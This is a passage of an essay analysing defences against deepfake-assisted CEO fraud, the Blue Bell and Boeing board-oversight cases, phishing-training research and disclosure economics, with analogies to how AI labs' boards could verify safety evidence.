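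So a request that forbids this call deserves much more suspicion than one that is merely confidential. There could be an innocent reason, such as the boss believing the phones are tapped, but then the two can meet. Urgency is seldom a good reason to skip the call. Few real deals collapse because someone took ten minutes to make a phone call, and if the boss can't be reached, a payment of €95 million can usually wait until the evening.

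Employees who are told to talk to nobody may become anxious and break the rule. Fraudsters can give them a friendly false lawyer who will settle their doubts, which probably makes the isolation more effective because the victims don't feel isolated.

An AI lab, where secrecy is normal, can list who is cleared to know about each sensitive project and share the list with those people. An employee who receives a strange request about an unreleased model would then know which colleagues they can ask without breaking any rule, and would not have to take the sender's word for it.

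### What three confirmations are worth

Some simple arithmetic shows why Molesini's several confirmations gave him so little protection. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose a finance director thinks there is a 10% chance that a request is fraudulent. The request then receives three confirmations, say a message, a phone call and an email. A genuine request always gets all three. A fraudster can fake any one of them 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the request is fraudulent after all three have arrived is

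0.1 × F / (0.1 × F + 0.9)

where F is the chance that a fraudulent request would get all three confirmations. Everything depends on F.

If the three channels are independent, the fraudster has to succeed three separate times, so F is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.000125. Of a million such requests, 900,000 would be genuine and 100,000 would be frauds, of which 12 or 13 would get all three confirmations. The three confirmations therefore reduce the chance of fraud from 10% to about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000.

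If one attacker controls all three channels, F is 1. All 100,000 frauds get their confirmations, as the genuine requests do, so the chance of fraud is still 10% after the message, the call and the email.

In practice the finance director won't know which of these situations applies. Suppose the attacker controls all three channels in 20% of frauds and has to fake each one separately in the other 80%. F is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.000125, or 0.2001, and the chance of fraud is about 2.2%. That is more than 1,500 times as high as with independent channels, even though the attacker has to fake each channel separately in most frauds.

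The table gives the chance of fraud after one, two and three confirmations.

| Confirmations received | Independent channels | 20% chance of one attacker controlling them all | One attacker certainly controls them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.028% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0014% | 2.2% | 10% |

If the channels are independent, each new confirmation cuts the risk about twentyfold. With a 20% chance of common control, a second confirmation helps slightly and a third makes almost no difference. A hundred more would not bring the risk below about 2.17%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from cases in which the attacker controls every channel.

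A single call-back through a channel that the attacker doesn't control reduces the risk much more. Assume that the attacker could still fake the answer 5% of the time. In the middle column, adding this call to the three confirmations cuts the risk of fraud from 2.2% to about 0.11%. For a payment of €95 million, that lowers the expected loss, before any recovery, from about €2.1 million to about €105,000. In the right-hand column, the call cuts the risk from 10% to 0.55%, a larger reduction than any number of messages from the attacker could achieve.

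The finance director can't look up the chance of common control, but there are clues to it. At Fideuram, the message, the call and the emails all reached Molesini unprompted, and all concerned a deal he had heard about from no one else. One person could have produced all three. When every confirmation is like this, it is safer to use the right-hand column.

The 5% is also optimistic for a voice, since listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. If a fraudster could fake each of the three confirmations that often, F would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, and the chance of fraud would fall only from 10% to about 5.4%, even with independent channels. Most of the protection in a call-back check therefore comes from dialling a number on file rather than from recognising the person who answers.

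Calling the chief executive on a number already on file can also fail if a fraudster has taken over the phone and answers it, perhaps in the chief executive's voice. The largest decisions are worth confirming by a second route that doesn't depend on that phone, such as a call to the chief executive's office or a meeting in person.

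## Ferrari and other failed attempts: which payment checks work

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from a man who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller said he was using a different mobile number because the matter was confidential. He described a deal that might run into problems over China and said it required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. According to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*, the request shocked the executive, who then began to notice slightly mechanical intonations in the voice.

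The Ferrari executive apologised, said he needed to verify the caller's identity, and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. According to Fortune (2024), the book was *Decalogue of Complexity* by Alberto Felice De Toni, a title few impostors would guess.

The question ended the fraud, but the executive asked it only because he was already suspicious. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the voice copied Vigna's southern Italian accent and that its tone faltered during a follow-up call. Newer software might not make that mistake. A company would get the same protection reliably only if its staff asked such a question at every unusual request for money, however good the voice sounded.

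A similar attempt on the British advertising group WPP became public in May 2024. Fraudsters used a WhatsApp account with a photo of the chief executive, Mark Read, to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the leader of one of WPP's agencies. Campaign Asia's *WPP chief exec Mark Read targeted by deepfake scammers* reports that they used YouTube footage and a voice clone of another senior executive in the meeting, while the person impersonating Read only typed in the chat window. They asked the agency leader to set up a new business, hoping to obtain money and personal details. The attempt failed, but it's unclear why. In a statement that Marketing-Interactive published, a WPP spokesperson credited "the vigilance of our people" without saying what they did to stop the fraud.

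In a March 2025 case, fraudsters obtained one payment but failed to get a second. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp. Someone posing as a lawyer had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. He then joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of the chief executive, and the next day he sent more than US$499,000. A day later the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. This second demand made him realise what had happened, and he alerted his bank, HSBC. If the fraudsters had not asked for more, they might have kept the first payment.

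The New York indictment includes an attempt that failed at a later stage. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* recounts that in October 2024 an employee of a large New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name, with a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. If the employee asked who else had signed, the false lawyer was scripted to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. Prosecutors say the group wanted about $2.85 million. The employee authorised the transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

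We can't tell from these cases how often any check works. A company that loses millions usually has to involve the police and its bank, but one that hangs up on an impostor can keep quiet, and most presumably do. Ferrari declined to comment, and its story reached the press through unnamed people. The failed attempts that become public also tend to have a memorable detail, such as the book in Ferrari's case. If another executive asked a clever question but then accepted an excuse, reports of the loss would probably leave out the question.

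### Checks that rest on advice and cases

Police and security firms recommend several payment checks, mostly without measurements of how much fraud each prevents. The Singapore police advise companies to verify sudden transfer instructions directly with the people concerned, through established channels. Sreedharan, who runs a security company, recommends a call-back check whenever someone asks for a transfer by voice (*Deepfake Voice Calls*, 2026).

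The frauds that succeeded provide some evidence for call-backs. The UK energy firm's director and the Arup employee both discovered the fraud by contacting the real boss or head office, but only after the money had gone. Fintech News Singapore reports that the same thing happened to the chief executive of a Singapore firm in April 2026. Someone posing as the chairman of the firm's headquarters rang him on WhatsApp and told him to arrange funding for an acquisition. The firm transferred US$36.3 million over five days. He discovered the fraud by asking the real chairman, which he could have done before the first transfer.

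A call-back won't help if the fraudster controls the phone being called, or if the person who answers has also been deceived, as Fideuram's chairman was. Nobody seems to have compared losses at companies that require call-backs with losses at similar companies that don't. The reasoning behind the check is strong, but it can only work if somebody makes the call. The most useful thing to measure is probably how often busy employees skip it, which a company could find out by sending its own staff false payment requests.

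The Ferrari executive used a shared secret, something that the real person knows and an impostor doesn't. A company can also agree on a code phrase in advance. Sreedharan recommends one for financial requests above a set amount, and warns against creating or confirming it on the same call as the request. With an improvised question, there is no phrase to steal beforehand, but the two people need to know each other fairly well, and an accounts clerk may never have discussed a book with the chief executive.

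A shared secret fails if the fraudster has read the messages that contain it. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, anyone with access to his mailbox could have named it. The person making the request should have to give the code phrase, because if the employee says it, an impostor can use it on somebody else. Even then, the phrase won't stop a request from a real chairman who has been deceived, because he will know it.

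Real bosses forget phrases and book titles, so a wrong answer doesn't prove fraud. It should lead to a call-back, and the employee has more reason to worry if the boss objects to one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme for suspicious conversations and illustrates it with an invented video call from someone impersonating Vigna. The scheme counts pressure tactics such as urgency or authority against a caller when they occur together and intensify, since any one of them is common in honest business. Avoiding verification is enough by itself to mark the conversation as suspect. This seems right, though an invented call can't show how well the scheme would work on real ones.

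Dual approval requires a fraudster to get past a second person. This appears to have saved the New York investment bank, where the back office could still stop a transfer that an employee had authorised. The value of dual approval depends on whether the second person looks at different evidence. Suppose each of two approvers would catch half of all frauds. Together they catch three quarters if they judge independently, but only half if the second signs because the first did. FACC's control was weaker still, because one employee held both sets of bank cards. There don't seem to be any good figures on how often second approvers refuse a fraudulent payment.

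Payee matching checks the name on the account rather than the person making the request. The payer's bank sends the payee's name to the bank that holds the account, which reports whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. The payer then decides whether to go ahead. The largest UK banks introduced this in 2020 as Confirmation of Payee, and since October 2025 an EU regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer the same check on euro transfers.

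Payee matching is well suited to invoice fraud, in which someone poses as a real supplier and sends "new" bank details, because the account will usually be in another name. It is much less useful against CEO fraud, where the false boss can name any payee. The finance director in Singapore paid a company whose account the fraudsters controlled, and Fideuram's chairman received a list of companies and their accounts. If the fraudsters gave the true names of the account holders, every name would have matched. Most of Fideuram's money also went to China and Hong Kong, which neither the UK nor the EU scheme covers. The effect of payee matching on CEO fraud is unclear, and it could make matters worse if an employee takes a matching name as proof that the payment is genuine.

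Companies can also delay unusual payments, for example by holding any large transfer to a new payee for a day. This gives the company time to make other checks and the fraudsters time to make a mistake. In the March 2025 case the second demand came the day after the payment, so a two-day hold might have saved all the money, but the fraudsters might simply have waited for the first payment to arrive before asking for more. At Arup the employee didn't contact head office until about a week after his transfers, so a one-day hold would have achieved nothing unless somebody had used the day to check. A hold is therefore best combined with a call-back. Some genuine deals have deadlines that a hold could disrupt, but a company can agree on exceptions before anyone is pressing for one.

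### Getting the money back

Fast recall is a way to recover money after a fraud has succeeded, and better figures support it. The victim tells their bank, which asks the receiving bank or the police to freeze the money before the fraudsters move it. In 2025 the recovery team at IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases it handled.

The 58% figure is encouraging, but it may overstate what a typical victim recovers. The team took on only a minority of the frauds reported to the centre, and these may have been the ones where the money could still be recovered. We also can't say exactly how much of the frozen money would have been lost without the team, because nobody withholds recall from some victims at random.

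Speed clearly matters in recovering stolen money. In the March 2025 case, the finance director raised the alarm a day after paying, when most of the money had already gone to Hong Kong. Police there withheld it the following day, and Singapore's police seized the remaining US$5,000 or so in a local account, so all of the money was secured. After the US$36.3 million fraud in April 2026, Singapore's police seized US$9.7 million locally, about 27%. The fraudsters had already sent about US$26.5 million to Hong Kong, where the police had to pursue it.

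Companies can sometimes recover money even after it has been sent abroad. The Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than Sgd 300,000* (2025) describes a trading company that got back all of its money with help from the United Arab Emirates and a rapid payment-intervention channel run by Interpol, the international police organisation. But police forces publicise their successes, so these stories aren't a reliable guide to how often companies recover their money. A company can improve its chances by keeping its bank's fraud number at hand and by not punishing employees who quickly report their own mistakes.

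### Whether training helps

Researchers have studied training much more thoroughly than any other check, and the results are disappointing. Most of this work concerns phishing, in which an email tricks someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving up a password.

The best evidence comes from an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, which sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The hospital system used ten different emails and randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a lesson on phishing. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had clicked on. Employees in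 the fifth group who clicked saw only an error page.

The odds of clicking were 9.5% lower in the trained groups. The absolute difference averaged 1.7 percentage points, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 employees who received an email. Click rates varied far more with the email's content. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

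The hospital system also required all employees to take a general security course each year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year. There is no sign here that the course helped, but this comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it had no group that never took the course.

One reason for the small effect is that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have learned something, or they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several reading-only lessons did worse with each one, although people who click often also get more lessons.

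*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found much the same at an American financial technology firm. The trial randomly assigned 12,511 employees to lectures, lectures with exercises, or no training, then sent each of them one simulated phishing email. Training had no significant effect on clicking or on reporting the email. But the untrained group had only 462 people, and at click rates around 10%, chance alone could move its result by almost three percentage points in either direction. The trial therefore could not have reliably detected an effect as small as the one in San Diego, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

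There is even some evidence that lessons do harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received lessons after clicking did worse than those who received none. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a smaller trial, found a slight benefit, but employees who only got an email warning them about the consequences of failing did just as well, so the reminder may matter more than the lesson.

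Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking on one email and seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of clicking on the next by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, after allowing for some people clicking more than others. Clicking had no bad consequences in these exercises, which may have emboldened people. Lessons that appealed to emotion and urged employees to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect. The estimates come from logs, without random assignment, so they are less reliable than the San Diego result.

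The recent study most favourable to training is *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025). More than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies received simulated emails throughout 2024, and anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 4.2% in the last quarter, and the researchers conclude that training halved the risk. Mandatory lessons may well work better than ones people can close. However, the study had no untrained group, and failure rates ranged from zero to 36% depending on the email. Easier emails later in the year could have produced the same drop.

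The study also reports that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and presents this as a sign of learning. With an average failure rate of 5.1%, someone with five emails left would have about a 77% chance of avoiding a second failure without learning anything.

Companies that sell training dispute the negative findings. In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, Grimes answered the San Diego study on behalf of KnowBe4, which supplied the hospital system's annual course. He argues that such studies are limited and don't run training as his company recommends, with lessons and simulated emails at least monthly, though the hospital system did send its emails about once a month. He says click rates among KnowBe4's customers fall from more than 30% to under 5%. Grimes acknowledges his bias, but the larger problem is that his figures have no untrained comparison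 group. In San Diego, changing the email alone could move the click rate across that whole range. His stronger argument is that technical defences also let some attacks through, so employees will always have to deal with a few.

The San Diego researchers tested Proofpoint's lessons. Proofpoint's *Training Efficacy* accepts that the results are poor, but argues that learning research predicts them, because people forget videos quickly and learn better by solving problems. It recommends interactive lessons within a day of the mistake, when the employee is less embarrassed. That may be good advice, but the study result it cites in support is the 19% figure, which comes from the minority who chose to finish. It also attributes the 1.7-point difference to annual training, when it came from the lessons given after a click.

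None of these trials tested whether employees would send money to someone posing as the chief executive, which is what matters most for CEO fraud. They measured clicks on links, and an employee who never clicks a bad link might still make the payment. In many of their campaigns, Rozema and Davis found one protection that seemed to work: somebody reported the email before others clicked. This is little help when the fraudster contacts a single employee and tells them to keep quiet. Training people to follow a procedure, such as ringing back before every large payment, may work better than training them to recognise deception, because an employee can follow the procedure without noticing anything wrong. I am more hopeful about that kind of training, but the phishing trials neither support nor refute it.

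### What payments have that governance decisions lack

Even a finance department that believes a fraudster's story has to give its bank an account number, a payee and an amount. The bank can check the payee's name, hold the money or ask for it back without knowing anything about the supposed takeover. This is why a recall could still recover part of Fideuram's money after its chairman had believed the story.

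A decision to release an AI model has no equivalent of the receiving bank, which can notice something odd about a payment and send it back. If the directors approve a release because of a false test result, the engineers who carry it out will probably rely on the same result. A lab would have to create an outside check by giving someone who neither approves the release nor carries it out both the evidence and the power to stop it.

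Some governance decisions are easier to reverse than others. A lab that pauses a training run because of a forged warning can restart it, though it loses some time and money. A board can reinstate a chief executive, but that doesn't undo the disruption or restore trust. A lab can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Delay is therefore the payment check that transfers best, because a hold is no more of a burden before an irreversible step than before a reversible one. As with payments, the hold only helps if someone uses it to examine different evidence.

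Companies also find out fairly quickly when a payment was fraudulent, so they can work out which check failed and fix it. A board that released a model because of a fabricated report might see no harm for months, or see harm and never trace it to the report, so it would have much less chance to learn which of its checks work.

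## Blue Bell and Boeing: safety facts that did not reach the board

A call-back check cannot detect a filtered input, because the input comes from the person it names and every sentence in it may be true. Two American lawsuits show how directors can meet their managers regularly and still not learn of a danger to the public. One concerned listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, and the other concerned two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

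Delaware courts let shareholders pursue the Blue Bell case in 2019 and the Boeing case in 2021. Both opinions came at an early stage, when judges take the shareholders' specific allegations as true and ask whether they would amount to a breach of duty, so neither contains trial findings. The shareholders had used their right to inspect company records before suing, so many of the allegations rest on minutes and emails, but nobody had yet questioned a witness.

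### Blue Bell: test results that stayed with managers

In early 2015, after three people had died, Blue Bell recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

Managers at Blue Bell had seen warning signs for years. The Texas Lawbook dates the first to 2009. A student study aid, StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, counts five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The defendants' lawyers argued in *Appellees' Answering Brief* (Dudderar, Dunkelberger and colleagues, 2019) that the results were only "presumptive" positives and that the shareholder had not connected them to the 2015 outbreak. Even if both points are right, directors of an ice-cream company would surely want to hear about ten positive tests in a year.

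Blue Bell's directors had plenty of chances to hear about safety problems. The board met every month and managers reported on operations, occasionally including food safety, according to Foley's *INSIGHT: New Corporate Board Procedures Advisable to Satisfy Duty of Oversight*. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) summarises the court's view that managers passed on some favourable information but left out important reports that pointed the other way. The directors seem to have first discussed the contamination in February 2015, after it had reached products.

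The board's minutes became the main evidence that safety facts had not reached it. When the lower court asked whether Blue Bell had a board-level reporting system, the defendants' lawyers offered monthly minutes from April 2014 to February 2015, a period that overlaps with many of the positive tests. The Supreme Court found no regular discussion of food safety in them. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) quotes the court's conclusion that the information "never made its way to the board".

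Below board level, Blue Bell did have a sanitation manual and a procedure for customer complaints, and it paid an outside laboratory and a food safety auditor to look for contamination. The lower court dismissed the case in 2018 because it thought the shareholder was complaining that these controls worked badly, not that they didn't exist. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the controls served managers, and nothing ensured that their findings reached the board. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no rule that managers must report to the board on it and no schedule for the board to discuss it.

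The information therefore stopped with senior managers. The chief executive, Paul Kruse, also chaired the board, and the head of operations reported to him. The suit accused both men of ignoring contamination risks. If the allegation is true, the warnings reached the chairman but not the other directors. The board had never asked for the test results, so a manager could leave them out of a monthly report without writing anything false, and might have believed that the plants had the problem under control.

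### Boeing: where the warnings stopped

The following account of Boeing comes from the judge's opinion in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The opinion draws on the shareholders' complaint and its supporting documents.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position tended to push the nose up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing found in an internal analysis that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would respond within four.

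The board approved the aircraft in August 2011. Three people at the meeting said that no director asked whether the larger engines affected safety. The directors asked about schedules, staffing and contracts, then left the final specifications to the chief executive.

Boeing's internal body for safety concerns, the Safety Review Board, had no link to the board of directors, and middle managers handled what it received. In summer 2018 a senior engineer at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He retired soon afterwards. In July the test department warned executives that pressure over production schedules was eroding safety margins. An employee relations director forwarded the letter to Boeing's chief engineer but described it as mainly a request for better pay and benefits. The director may have misdescribed it deliberately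 or just read it carelessly, but in either case the chief engineer could have corrected the error by reading the letter. This is a good argument for passing on primary evidence along with any summary.

Some employees' complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the board. Boeing's lawyer told the court that he knew of nothing to suggest anyone had briefed the directors on MCAS before the first crash. Up to this point, as at Blue Bell, no manager had to lie to the board because the directors had not asked. Boeing's technical pilots did deceive the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, about how the software worked.

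### What Boeing's directors received after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. From then on, Boeing's directors knew that something was wrong. Nearly all the information they got from the company came from Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive and chairman, or from managers under him.

| Date | What the directors received | What it told them about safety |
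|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2018 | Half-page email | A damaged airspeed indicator; the fleet is safe |
| 13 November | Memo about a Wall Street Journal article on MCAS | The article is "categorically false"; existing crew procedures are adequate |
| 18 November | Letter after another newspaper article | The aircraft is safe; the press is speculating |
| 23 November | "Optional" phone call, with no minutes | According to managers' talking points, how MCAS works and a planned software update |
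| 16–17 December | Regular board meeting | Little: short slots on supply problems and legal matters |
| 16 January 2019 | Monthly business summary | One paragraph on the investigation; possible software "enhancements" |
| 13 February | Monthly business summary | The planned update again; no mention of the crash |

The FAA had meanwhile estimated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years on average unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this. At a steady rate, that means an 11% to 17% chance of another crash within 132 days, the time that passed before the second crash. Managers told the board that the aircraft was safe and did not brief directors on this risk. Directors who had seen the estimate might still have kept the aircraft flying, but they would have known the risk of doing so.

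The directors' one independent source was the press, which was reporting that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. On 13 November a director, Arthur Collins, sent Muilenburg a summary of the coverage and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. Muilenburg told the board that the article was wrong, and there is no sign that anyone questioned his answer. The directors checked the coverage only with the chief executive of the company it criticised. This is the same mistake as ringing Fideuram's chairman to confirm an order he already believed was genuine. The directors should have asked the engineers revising the software, or an investigator from outside the company.

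At its February meeting, the board formally decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished, although the regulators had relied on what Boeing told them. On 10 March, 13 days after the meeting ended, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The board held a call on whether to ground the aircraft only after the FAA had done so.

Lying is harder to rule out in this second period. Zurn describes the managers' reports as "one-sided at best and false at worst". Muilenburg later said that Boeing would have grounded the fleet after the first accident if it had known then what it had since learned. He began to receive weekly reports of engineers' safety concerns only in late 2019, so on some points he may have misled the board because he had been deceived himself. He was less innocent on other points, because when the FAA ordered changes to the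 flight manual in November 2018, he warned Boeing's finance chief not to let the manual restrict deliveries.

Boeing's board later agreed to settle the lawsuit for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, so the allegations were never tested at trial. Boeing estimated in 2020 that the crisis had cost it at least $22.5 billion, and the settlement is about 1% of that.

### What the law asks of directors

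Both cases concerned a duty named after Caremark, a 1996 Delaware case. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports critical risks to the board. They breach the duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In the Blue Bell opinion, the Delaware Supreme Court said that a board must at least "try". It expected more effort where a risk is "mission critical", as contaminated food is to an ice-cream maker.

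The duty doesn't require directors to know everything, prevent every disaster or set up a committee. Zurn wrote that the list of failings at Blue Bell was not a checklist for other companies. Goodwin (2019) points out that a reporting system can fail without the directors being in breach. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Courts call this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

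Directors may still rely on their managers, just as the Austrian courts held in the FACC case that directors may rely on a properly informed colleague. But Zurn adds a condition that I think improves on the Austrian rule. Directors can take managers' silence about a danger such as listeria as reassurance only if the company has a system that would have brought them the bad news.

Passing inspections doesn't satisfy the duty either. Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations, and Boeing's directors pointed to the FAA's certification, but neither is evidence that anyone was informing the board about safety.

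### Does the duty reward paperwork?

Foley calls the Blue Bell ruling "bad facts making bad law" because the company had robust safety procedures where it made the ice cream. On this view, the court punished directors for lacking a committee and detailed minutes, which do not themselves prevent contamination. Some later advice to directors supports this complaint. Weil Gotshal (2021) told them that documenting their oversight might matter even more in litigation. Boeing had handed over more than 630,000 pages, and Zurn inferred that any helpful evidence missing from them did not exist. A board that discussed safety but kept no record would therefore look no better to the court than one that never discussed it.

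However, Boeing's directors had paperwork, and it did not protect them in court. Their slides called safety an "enduring value", their audit committee reviewed risk every year, and managers updated them on the aircraft's certification. Zurn found that these documents were about production and money, and held that safety taglines were not oversight.

That answers only the simplest version of the objection. A board with a safety committee and long minutes would probably be safe in court even if its members barely listened. Boeing created a committee to review its aircraft policies in April 2019, but at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions, only one director was present.

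A written requirement can still change what managers do. Blue Bell's managers could keep the positive tests from the board by saying nothing. If the board had required a monthly count, the managers would have had to report the number or falsify it, and falsifying it is riskier than silence and leaves evidence. I think some managers would still falsify the count, but fewer than would stay quiet about a subject nobody had raised.

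### What the boards could have done

Directors could have put safety first on the agenda of every meeting, a practice that already existed in 2018 but that nobody had brought to Boeing. After the second crash, Collins told a fellow Boeing director that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both had served on the board, had begun with product quality and safety, before any discussion of finances.

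The board has to decide what goes into the safety item, or managers will fill it with whatever they already measure. In March 2019 Muilenburg added "safety metrics" to his monthly report for the first time. They counted injuries and lost workdays among employees, not the risk of an aircraft crashing. Blue Bell's directors could have asked for every positive listeria test at each plant, with the laboratory's report attached. The board of an AI lab could do the same with tests for dangerous abilities, and also ask which tests were not run.

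A committee gives a few directors time to understand the subject and a reason to question people below the chief executive. Within weeks of Boeing's reforms, the heads of engineering and of safety for its commercial aircraft presented to the board for the first time. In May the new committee formally asked what had caused the crashes, which no Boeing committee had done before, although the directors could have asked in November without a committee.

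A standing agenda item and a committee both depend on what managers report to the board. At Boeing and Blue Bell the chief executive chaired the board, so the directors also needed a reporting line that bypassed him. In June 2019 a Boeing director proposed sending the Safety Review Board's reports to the audit committee, and in September the board created an organisation to investigate employees' anonymous safety concerns and cases of undue pressure. Blue Bell could have asked its outside laboratory to send a copy of every positive result to a director who did not work for the company.

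Such a line has drawbacks. Directors may receive hundreds of minor complaints that they can't judge, so someone independent of the chief executive has to sort them. Managers may become more guarded with a board that bypasses them, an effect economists have modelled. Collins worried that even one meeting devoted to quality might look like a loss of confidence in management.

A fixed schedule removes much of that awkwardness. If the head of safety meets the committee every quarter without the chief executive in the room, neither side has to explain why it wanted to talk. The committee should also have to approve any decision to dismiss the head of safety or cut their pay, because otherwise the chief executive controls this channel too.

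## What research finds about boards that rely on managers

Boeing's directors could have pressed their chief executive harder after the first crash. But a chief executive who expects hard questions has a reason to tell the board less, so a tougher board may end up knowing less. Economists have modelled this problem, and have also worked out when a manager can get away with hiding a bad result. There is less evidence from real boards than there is theory, but it broadly supports the idea that directors' effectiveness depends on how easily they can get information.

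### Why a tougher board may learn less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira set out the best-known version of this argument in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). In their model, the chief executive knows more about the company than the board does. The board advises the chief executive on a decision and also monitors them, which means it may take the decision itself. The chief executive wants the advice, because it makes the company more successful, but doesn't want to lose control.

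The board needs the chief executive's information both to advise and to monitor. If the chief executive shares it, the advice gets better, but the board also becomes more likely to step in. The chief executive therefore shares only when the better advice is worth the added risk of losing control. An independent board steps in more readily, which makes sharing riskier. If the board is independent enough, the chief executive stops sharing, and the board has to do both jobs with little information.

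As an invented example, suppose a chief executive values good advice at 10 and keeping control at 40. Sharing information with the board is worthwhile for the chief executive if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 25 percentage points. The chief executive would therefore share everything if that raised the chance by 20 points, but nothing if it raised it by 30. Shareholders might then do better with the friendlier board, even though they would prefer the tougher one if both had the same information.

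The argument is weaker if the board has other ways to learn what is happening, because directors who can read the test logs themselves lose much less when the chief executive withholds information. So the model supports giving directors their own access to records at least as much as it supports choosing friendlier directors. A company could also have different people advise and monitor the chief executive, but the monitors would be no better informed if the advisers kept what they heard confidential.

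### When silence gives a manager away

Even a manager who is reluctant to share information may be unable to hide much. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds from 0 to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or say "at least six", but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later and can hold the seller to the claim.

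Buyers assume the worst that fits a seller's words, so the seller does best by giving the true number. If a seller claims to have "at least six" apples, buyers assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers assume there are none, because a seller with three would have said "at least three". Grossman found that giving the true number is best even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again.

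Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The buyer treats any missing data as bad news, so the salesman discloses everything.

Suppose an AI lab's directors know that the lab has tested whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a manager's summary of the test leaves out the score, the directors should conclude that the score was bad. A manager who expects this gains nothing by leaving it out.

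This conclusion depends on three conditions. Someone must be able to check the reported results, or the manager could invent a better score. The directors must notice a missing result and conclude that it was bad, which is hard to do to a colleague at a meeting. And reporting must cost the manager nothing. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, shows that if results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and reporting costs the manager the equivalent of 5 points, results below 10 stay hidden.

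Milgrom also considered a buyer who, like a director with limited time, can take in only some of the data. The salesman then picks the most favourable items, so the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst item shown. Suppose a lab has 200 test results spread evenly from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, and a manager puts the ten best in a summary. Those ten will average about 97, while all 200 average 50. Directors will badly overestimate how safe the model is if they take the ten as typical, but they can allow for the selection if they know that the manager chose the ten from 200 results.

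### Results that may not exist

The most important condition is that the directors know the manager has a result. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which a board usually can't do. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) dropped this assumption while asking why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't harm the company. If some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it, a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

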